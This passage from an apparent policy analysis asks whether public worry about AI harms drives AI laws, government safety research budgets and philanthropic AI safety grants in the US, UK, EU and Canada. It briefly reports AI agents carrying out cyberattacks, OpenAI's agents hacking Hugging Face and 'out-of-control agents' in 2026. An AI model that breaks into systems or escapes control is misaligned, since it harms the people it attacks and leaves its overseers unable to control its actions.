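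Companies were also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A law that requires existing practices is easier for a company to accept, and it stops rivals from gaining an advantage by dropping their precautions.

### The battle of the polls over SB 1047

Polls were much more prominent in the 2024 fight over SB 1047. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. An earlier poll had found 77% support among California voters. Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill and paid for the national poll.

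The Chamber of Commerce's poll found the opposite, with 46% against a proposal like SB 1047 and 28% in favour. Its question mentioned the argument that burdensome rules would drive companies and jobs out of the state. According to The American Prospect, Wiener called it a manipulative "push poll", meaning one that steers people towards an answer, and said it described a bill nobody had written.

The most credible figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, which reports that more than six in ten voters supported the bill. The institute, which favours regulation, agreed the wording of the questions with an economist who opposed the bill. Each side could object to wording that favoured the other, which is a decent safeguard when most respondents have probably never heard of the bill.

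Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. OpenAI had warned that businesses might leave the state, and Nancy Pelosi had urged him not to sign (Fortune, 2024). In his veto message, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 adopted some of their recommendations. Broad support for SB 1047 may have made it harder for him to drop the subject, though in his message he instead cited the need for rules based on evidence.

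Showing that a poll changed a vote would require evidence that a politician was opposed or undecided, saw the poll and then switched, ideally with notes or interviews explaining why. The 80% poll couldn't have changed any legislator's vote on SB 1047, because it came out when the bill was already on Newsom's desk. It was also a sponsor's poll about the sponsor's own bill, so it supported a position the sponsor already held. Voters in these polls didn't have to choose between a law on catastrophic risk and one on jobs, so Newsom couldn't have learned the public's ranking from them.

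Voters have more direct power over a ballot measure than over a bill. In late 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media were each preparing a measure on children and chatbots for California's 2026 ballot. OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI systems for children. CalMatters (2026) reported that they merged the two in January. OpenAI probably expected voters to side with a children's charity, though the wish to avoid an expensive campaign could also explain the compromise.

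### A law for the last-ranked harm, but none for jobs

New York also passed a frontier-model law in 2025, the RAISE Act. The legislature first passed a version tougher than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The state finalised the act after further negotiations, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted such a law too, so three large states now regulate a kind of harm that Americans rank near the bottom.

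Congress has passed no broad law on AI and jobs, although most Americans want the government to protect workers. The federal government has mostly tried to limit regulation, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Fortune reports that 67% of adults disapprove of how President Trump is handling AI.

Comparing a state law with a gap in federal law is a little unfair, because Congress passes few laws on AI. But the states haven't done much about job loss either. Some fund retraining programs, such as a manufacturing academy in Baltimore, and Illinois forbids employers to discriminate when they use AI to choose between applicants. California's legislature passed an AI bill on employment in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025).

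Cost probably explains much of the difference. A frontier-model law requires a handful of very rich companies to write reports, while a law that really protected jobs would have to restrict millions of employers or spend a great deal of public money. Economists also disagree about what would work. Low expectations may also reduce the pressure on politicians. CBS News (2026) found that in May 2026 two-thirds of Americans thought federal policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately, and those people were especially likely to expect job losses.

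### Polls and data centers before the midterms

Early in 2026 the AI Policy Institute ran two polls of likely voters, one in ten competitive House districts and one in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both polls 81% preferred guardrails on AI, while 8% and 6% wanted no regulation (*New Polling*, 2026). The institute wants protection against catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and its sister organisation lobbies for AI laws. That organisation's head of government affairs presented the results as a message from voters to lawmakers.

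The polls show that a candidate could support AI rules without offending many people, but so few voters put AI first that the polls don't show anyone would lose a seat for opposing such rules. Respondents were also choosing between guardrails and no guardrails, so a voter worried about scams and a voter worried about extinction would have given the same answer.

Data centers, which became an issue in several major races, are the best evidence that laws follow public opinion. Brennen writes that for about 15 years states did little about them except offer tax breaks. In the first half of 2026, states passed 28 data center laws, many of which protect households from higher electricity bills or give officials more control over construction. Republican states such as Alabama and Idaho passed some of these laws. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

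The subject fits what voters were telling pollsters about electricity costs and local data centers. Legislators could also act on it with their existing powers over utilities and planning. The new members of Congress elected in November don't take their seats until January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the campaign will affect federal law.

### Copying and federal pressure

Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws have much in common, including disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors and plans for responding to a crisis. Most of those passed in 2026 build on the laws California and New York passed in 2025. If the other ten states adapted those two laws, the twelve are much weaker evidence of public demand than twelve independent decisions would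 be.

But copying can't explain why states chose the chatbot laws. California and New York had passed frontier-model laws in the same year, and those were just as easy to copy. By July 2026, only Illinois had followed with a full bill, while Connecticut had adopted only the whistleblower protections. The preference for chatbot laws fits with legislators responding to the public's greater interest in children.

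It is also what one would expect if they were avoiding a fight with Washington. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but said the federal government should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data center infrastructure. Those became two of the busiest areas of AI legislation in 2026. Brennen thinks both would have attracted attention anyway, and found no simple sign that the threat had worked. AI laws had passed in 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of states under full Democratic control, and states with more federal broadband money at stake were not clearly more cautious.

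Companies can also encourage states to copy each other's laws. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, OpenAI had opposed earlier frontier-model bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, describing it as a way for a few large states to set a national standard. A developer that already has to comply in California loses little if Illinois adopts similar rules, and gains a good deal if they discourage other states from writing forty different versions.

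### One European law for both kinds of harm

The European Union addresses near-term harms and catastrophic risk in a single law, the AI Act. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". By default, a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

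The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the polling on AI, so its basic design can't be a response to the fears pollsters have recorded since. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, during negotiations. Public worry could have influenced those rules, but so could ChatGPT's sudden success.

Adding those rules didn't push the near-term protections out of the act. Businesses' complaints have threatened those protections more. In May 2026, shortly before most of the act was due to apply, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement to modify and simplify parts of it. The Commission had proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, which include hiring, because of compliance costs and unfinished technical standards, not because it wanted to concentrate on existential risk.

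## Public research budgets: what governments pay for

AI laws cost governments fairly little, but research competes with hospitals and schools for tax money, so a budget is better evidence than a law of what officials think is worth paying for.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models and study how to make them safer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) plans to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, a 9% cut before inflation. DSIT says the money will maintain current operations.

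The four years add up to £240 million, or 12% of the £2 billion that the government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £2 billion also pays for a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research. Separately, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, nearly seven times the institute's budget. Some of that will go to explainable AI and to systems that keep a person involved in decisions, which many people would call safety research. Britain therefore spends more than £60 million a year on AI safety, but the total depends on which research counts as safety research.

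DSIT published these plans in October 2025, before most of the recent rise in fear of AI, so they can't be a response to it. DSIT says it may move money between programmes and years, so ministers could still react, but they don't seem to have done so on any scale. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at $10 million and called that about an eighth of the British figure. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or roughly £60 million.

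In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, shared with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children.

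The new priorities include fraud and child abuse, near-term harms that probably worry more people than biased software does. Critics could still reasonably say that the government had dropped one near-term harm, bias, in favour of catastrophic ones. But Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that it had never spent much on bias.

The new name can be explained without public opinion. Kyle cited national security and economic growth, and diplomacy may also have mattered. Three days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had told other governments that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

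### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute also runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project, for research on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend. It has more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, so the average project could receive at most about

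£27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000

and less if part of the fund was kept back for the second round, planned for that summer.

Only part of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funds, as well as UKRI and government bodies in Canada and Australia. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, notes that nobody has published how much most of them gave. Adding the £27 million to the budgets of the institute and UKRI would count some of the money twice.

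The arrangement lets private donors draw on the institute's scientists and reputation, and helps the government do more with a flat budget. But companies could steer research on the weaknesses of their own products. An advisory board of outside scientists provides some protection, though one of its seven members works at Google DeepMind.

Ministers did mention the public when they announced these grants. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research addresses it directly. The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that this fund, too, was meant to raise public confidence and so lead to wider use of AI.

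Neither announcement cited a poll. The ministers had already decided to get more people to use AI, and they treated public opinion as an obstacle to that policy. If they had asked why people distrust AI, they would have heard a lot about jobs and privacy, which alignment research does very little to address. Alignment research does fit the widespread wish for AI to stay under human control. That overlap may help ministers defend the spending, but there is no sign that it led them to propose it.

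### Nvidia's computers

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. That is $50 million a year, more than half of the institute's own budget. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) lists among the beneficiaries BOLD, an Oxford-led laboratory; SOFAIR, a project led by University College London; and Imperial College London. Much of the work concerns AI agents, the security of large models and the safety of robots.

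Nvidia's $250 million pledge to U.K. AI safety research consists of computing capacity supplied through British cloud companies, not grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Universities therefore can't use it to hire anyone. The $250 million is the estimated value of services that run on Nvidia's own products, so the pledge could cost the company considerably less.

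The timing of Nvidia's pledge fits a response to public alarm better than anything in the British budget does. *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), from the Austrian news site trend.at, linked the pledge to months of public debate about AI's dangers, set off by a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. But Nvidia would have known about those attacks even if the public had ignored them, and its customers would be reluctant to buy chips for agents that break into other people's computers.

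### The small American centre

The American counterpart of the British institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration created the center as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

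For the 2026 financial year, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million to expand its work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current budget at $11 million and the White House's request for 2027 at $28 million. The White House would make this increase in funding for AI testing while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million over the same year.

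The first reason NIST officials Gates and Szakal give for the increase is to speed up innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's dominance over foreign competitors. They also want the centre to test commercial systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and to analyse advanced Chinese models. The public also fears hacking, but the officials do not list jobs, misinformation or public worry among their reasons.

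NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out much the same remit. The centre evaluates "demonstrable risks", looks for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' systems and represents American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. The remit does not mention bias or fairness.

Some House members and OpenAI have pressed for a larger budget. In April 2026 a group of House members asked the leaders of the appropriations committee, who draft the spending bills, to fully fund NIST's work on AI testing, security and interpretability. They argued that the country needed it to keep its edge (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and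 authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, and the money has to come from an appropriations bill. Congress was still working on the 2027 appropriations bills in November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of them.

Public anxiety has not obviously helped the centre in the meantime. As reports of out-of-control agents multiplied in 2026, it lost one director within days and another within months, and it stopped publishing its findings. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The failure to fill the director's post suggests that the government was not responding quickly to public worry.

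### AI Forge and research on control

AI Forge is a newer programme from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its second round offers American universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million, according to Manifund. Ten such awards would cost more than the centre's 2026 allocation.

DARPA's *AI Forge* lists three priorities: interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it within set limits) and adversarial robustness (making it hard to trick or sabotage). GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds assurance (justifying trust in a system as conditions change) as a fourth for the second round. The research challenges include keeping control over AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves and checking scientific results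 from systems that exceed human expertise.

This is very close to what people who fear loss of control would ask for, even though rogue AI ranks near the bottom of the public's list. DARPA's reasons don't depend on public opinion. An army can't use an agent that might exceed its orders. DARPA (2026) also argues that companies neglect such problems because solving them brings no immediate profit, which is a standard argument for public funding.

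The priorities come from America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. Universities, AI companies and government officials choose and manage the projects through a forum run by a nonprofit, according to NSF's *AI Forge*. The nearly 130 responses to DARPA's request for information about the idea are evidence of demand among universities that would like the money, though DARPA treats them as proof of nationwide demand. The arrangement is a good example of Culpepper's quiet politics.

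All of this is small compared with what the US government spends on using AI. Kovac (2026) reported in July, in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, that the government had made this pledge even though overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is 500 times the centre's annual allocation, though it may cover several years.

### What happened to research on fairness

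NSF once had dedicated programmes for both kinds of harm, run with private partners. From 2019, NSF and Amazon jointly funded research on fairness in AI, each contributing up to $10 million. In 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked charitable funders concerned with catastrophic risk.

The Trump administration has since turned against research on fairness. In April 2025 NSF said it was cancelling awards that no longer fitted its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring. It is hard to say how many dealt with biased algorithms, because researchers study the subject under many programmes. A federal judge later ordered NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers, so the number of cancellations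 overstates the lasting loss.

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 and rejected a proposed 57% cut, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the choice of research targets. But fairness research did not return as a funding priority, and none of AI Forge's four themes covers it.

These cuts are a clear case of research funding moving against public concern. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 55% of Americans and 55% of AI experts were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI. Misinformation, the other target of the cuts, ranks near the top of concerns in most polls.

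Partisan politics explains the cancellation of the fairness grants far better than the distraction argument does. Federal support for research on fairness fell while support for research on control grew, as would be expected if control research had displaced fairness research. But the administration cancelled the grants as part of a wider campaign against diversity programmes, which also hit education and medicine. Within two months it had also taken the word "safety" out of the centre's name, which officials worried about extinction would hardly have done. No evidence has emerged that the cancelled fairness money went to AI Forge.

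### Canada, where jobs got a share

Canada's 2024 budget is unusual because it funded AI safety and help for workers in the same package. Out of C$2.4 billion for AI, the government gave C$50 million to a new AI safety institute and another C$50 million to retrain workers AI might displace. Each sum is about 2% of the total. Most of the rest was for computing power.

| Programme | Money | Main targets | Source |
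|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | DSIT |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly private | AI acting against its developers' intentions | UK government |
| CAISSI (US) | $11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Cyber, chemical and biological threats; Chinese models | Gates and Szakal |
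| AI Forge (US) | About $1.5 million per award | Interpretability, control, robustness, assurance | Manifund |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Risks from advanced AI | Canada's 2024 budget |

Canada's equal split looks like a response to the public's most consistent concern, but the money for workers pays for training courses, not research. Worried workers may well prefer that. Jobs are absent from the table, but governments do study employment through statistical offices and economics grants that are not labelled AI safety. The table shows that officials who set up a programme under the heading of safety or security mostly choose harms that experts and security agencies rank high.

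### How patients moved medical research money

Medical research gives a much better measurement of outside pressure, because the US government has recorded its spending on each disease for decades. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best used those records in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012). She followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, when patients' groups multiplied, and compared each disease's federal research funding with its advocates' lobbying spending the year before, adjusting for deaths from the disease.

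Each additional $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more in research funding the following year. Applied to AI, that ratio would put the price of the $17 million increase requested for the American centre at

$17,000,000 ÷ 25 = $680,000

This should not be taken literally, because AI companies and campaign groups already spend far more than that in Washington, on many subjects at once, and the centre is still tiny. The medical figure is also a correlation. A group may raise more money and lobby harder just when a scientific breakthrough has made its disease a better investment, in which case some of the extra funding would have come anyway. Comparing lobbying with the next year's budget reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

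Best also found that politicians came to see patients, more than scientists, as the people whom research funding was for. Advocates popularised comparing diseases by "dollars per death", and funding became more closely tied to mortality. Diseases that people tend to blame on the patient, such as lung cancer, lost out on funding because fewer people campaigned for them. Organised pressure therefore changed how money was divided between diseases, and a public ranking of AI harms would need to have a similar effect to shape funding for safety research.

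*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, examines how lobbying for rare diseases relates to funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Under American law, a rare disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, and most voters have never heard of most of these diseases. General public concern can hardly explain why one gets more money than another, so the role of organised groups is easier to isolate.

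Hegde and Sampat found that diseases whose advocates lobbied more received more "soft earmarks", passages in the reports accompanying spending bills in which Congress urges NIH to pay attention to a particular disease. These passages usually aren't legally binding, but diseases that received them then got more NIH funding. NIH depends on Congress for its budget, so it has good reason to follow such requests. The study is observational, however, and lobbyists may sometimes persuade Congress by telling it something true and useful about the science.

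AI safety research already depends on the same kind of passage. The American centre's $10 million comes from the explanatory statement attached to the 2026 spending bill, and House members wrote their letter to try to get a better passage for 2027.

A patients' group is better placed than a worried public to influence research budgets, because it can name the budget line it wants to increase, knows when the committee drafts the bill, and comes back the following year to check. Parents who have lost a child also make very effective witnesses. When most Americans say they worry about losing jobs to AI, a legislator learns that the public cares about the subject, but she doesn't learn which research to fund. Voters won't punish her for choosing the wrong project, and few will notice if she doesn't fund any.

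The comparison with AI is weakest on the role of victims. Extinction would leave no survivors to lobby for research, so the people calling for it are mostly scientists and campaigners, some of whom would receive the grants. Bereaved parents do lobby over chatbot harms to children, and one of them, Megan Garcia, helped to win a law in California. But she wanted companies to change their products at once, which a five-year study would not have achieved. Unions can lobby on jobs as well as any patients' group, but they generally want protection, retraining or a say in how employers use AI rather than research.

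Few people also oppose research on diseases, whereas research on AI bias has determined political opponents, and even a large number of well-organised advocates could not easily have protected it in 2025. AI harms also have no agreed measure equivalent to dollars per death. Advocates for heart disease research can shame Congress by showing that it spends less per death on heart disease than on another illness. Advocates for research on cloned-voice scams can't make a similar comparison with research on rogue agents, partly because governments do not record AI research spending by harm.

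## Grant records: what philanthropists pay for

Governments don't record their AI research spending by harm, but many foundations publish the date, size and recipient of each grant. Readers can work out fairly well from these lists what donors paid for and when they started. The donors' motives are harder to establish, because foundations write their own explanations.

### One funder gives most of the money

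The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2026 Manifund put Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $409 million for 2025 and expected $1 billion for 2026. Manifund listed twelve other funders, most of which also concentrate on catastrophic risk.

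| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a web page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its plan to give "up to" this much to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | A job advertisement |
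| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | The results of its main 2026 round |
| Seven smaller funds | $32m | $138m | Mostly estimates |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Longview advises wealthy donors, Astralis pools money from more than a dozen of them, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

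This money does produce research that would probably not exist otherwise. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a nonprofit laboratory's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, with support from Coefficient Giving, SFF and others. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) describes recent grants that include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

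Coefficient also restricts which harms some of its programmes will consider. Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Manifund notes that Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient would presumably reject a proposal for an institute on biased hiring software.

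### How far to trust the totals

Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants itself. Another small fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, gives some of its money through Manifund's platform. Moskovitz personally funds $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and has promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer fund, and some of that may also be in Coefficient's billion. A deliberately high estimate of the overlap for 2026 adds these gifts to everything BlueDot gives away, the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund, and $2 million that passed from one small fund to Lightcone:

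$29m + $5m + $11m + $2.8m + $2m ≈ $50 million

This is under 3% of $1.85 billion, so double counting hardly matters.

The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million of the 2026 total, about 35%, but all four figures are rough estimates. If those funders gave half as much as Manifund expects, the total would fall to roughly $1.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work on making society and AI systems safer. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients.

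The totals also include some money for other causes. Coefficient's $409 million combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a second fund, which Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes as supporting work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Some of the $85 million still concerns AI, but excluding all of it would reduce the 2025 total to $481 million. Macroscopic's $100 million includes money for animal welfare.

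Other grants are missing. Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which is more than its public database shows for the whole AI fund. The $160 million for Resolution isn't in the database either. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The errors therefore go in both directions, and a reasonable guess for the 2025 total is around half a billion dollars.

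Manifund's larger database, Trace, doesn't remove these problems. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026. By November the figure was $3.5 billion, but much of the increase may be old grants that the team had only just found. Manifund warns on Trace's website that AI assigned most of the grants' topic labels and that the totals for secretive funders are guesses. Trace has individual records for only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's money.

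### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. MacArthur says the aim is to give people a stake in the future of AI. Under "security" the foundations mention driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so the programme is much closer to the harms that worry the public than most of Coefficient's grants are.

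Humanity AI has five years to spend its money, so the average is

$500 million ÷ 5 = $100 million a year

By that measure, the funders in Manifund's table gave almost six times as much in 2025 and will give more than eighteen times as much in 2026. The direction of this comparison is probably right, but the ratios are very rough.

Humanity AI has pledged $500 million, but its first grants, announced in May 2026, total $18 million, less than a fifth of the pledge's yearly average. The ten foundations will also make many of the grants separately, through their existing programmes. If Ford counts a workers' rights project it would have funded anyway, the pledge will add less than $500 million in new money.

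Much of the money on both sides goes to things other than research. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the first Humanity AI grants pay for public education about AI, journalism, policy research and help for grassroots groups that want a say in AI standards. Funders concerned with catastrophic risk also pay for career changes, conferences and media. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger puts Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety at $157 million in 2025, or 38% of the $409 million. A fair comparison would add the other catastrophic-risk funders' research grants to that figure and compare the total with philanthropic funding for research on near-term harms, but nobody has added up that funding.

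The $100 million leaves out other giving related to near-term harms. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $50 million in completed grants and another $50 million promised for 2026. The first $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that few of them specialise in technology, and they include dance companies and a youth orchestra. The recipients can spend the grants however they like, so it would be odd to count the money as research on AI's harms.

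The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) mentions a larger programme, in which the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and other funders will spend $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year. The money will pay for AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. These tools may do a lot of good without reducing any of the harms in the polls.

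Funders concerned with catastrophic risk also pay for some work on near-term effects. Coefficient is giving Epoch AI, a research group, $68 million over three years, partly for new programmes on the economics of AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a separate funding call from Coefficient, worth $10–30 million, for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing in poorer countries.

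The gap in 2025 would close only if philanthropists had given another $466 million in uncounted grants for work on near-term harms. Some uncounted grants surely exist, since universities and civil rights groups have many donors, but a total that large seems unlikely.

### The grants started years before the worry

Public concern did not come before donors' funding for research on existential risk, so it did not prompt that funding. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that the institute had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the programme.

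AI safety research was once a tiny field. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early investigation of the subject, found that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. In March 2017 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was a nonprofit at the time (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The grant gave the funder a seat on OpenAI's board, which it hoped to use to influence the laboratory's work on safety.

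SFF has organised roughly $216 million in funding since it began in 2019. Its yearly totals for 2023 to 2026 add up to $173 million, which leaves about $43 million for the years through 2022. In December 2022, 7% of Americans named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

Musk's gift came almost eight years before that survey. Nobody asked the same question in 2015, and the idea of dangerous machines wasn't new, but awareness was probably not much higher then. Public opinion therefore almost certainly didn't start this funding, though it could have helped it grow.

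Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The share of Americans naming AI as an extinction risk also rose, more than doubling between April 2024 and August 2026. Growing public worry might have encouraged donors, but rapid progress in AI could have alarmed the public and donors independently.

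Funding may also influence how the public ranks AI harms. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and it runs a programme that pays people to make videos and other media about AI's dangers. Coefficient also funds media, as part of its effort to bring people into the field. Some Americans who now think of AI when a pollster mentions extinction may have got the idea from something these donors funded.

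Differences between funders also give reason to doubt that awareness has driven the growth. SFF's total fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025 while awareness was rising, although Tallinn was presumably exposed to the same public opinion as Moskovitz and Tuna.

The timing of Coefficient's growth during 2026 is more suggestive. Berger wrote in his March letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September Coefficient was on track to commit roughly three times as much as in 2025. It committed $352 million in August alone, a month after AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Coefficient can move quickly, and once approved $10 million for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. But it had already announced the Resolution grant in July, and plans for an organisation that size presumably began well before the hack. If the hack did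 speed up the giving, it probably did so directly, because Coefficient was already funding people who worked on this kind of failure.

### What the funders give as their reasons

The fullest explanation is Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made AI a priority in 2016, judged the cause by three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more work would help). He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If such AI arrived, misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe.

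Other things being equal, a problem with a 10% chance of arising must be at least ten times as serious as a certain one to deserve the same attention. Karnofsky thought the stakes were more than high enough to outweigh the low probability. He was less sure that anyone could do useful work on a technology that might be a century away, but conversations with researchers persuaded him that some of the technical problems could already be studied.

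Karnofsky tentatively judged job loss a less likely focus because he expected it to develop gradually, giving society time to respond, and to do less extreme damage. He also thought it somewhat less neglected. Job loss is the public's most consistent concern, but the criteria did not include how many people were worried. This is good evidence against public influence, because a funder considered a popular harm and explained why it would probably spend its money elsewhere.

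Experts influenced donors, though some had much more influence than others. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quotes Musk attributing his $10 million gift to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Karnofsky asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. Most seemed generally supportive but hadn't spent much time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers he suspected were sceptics declined to talk.

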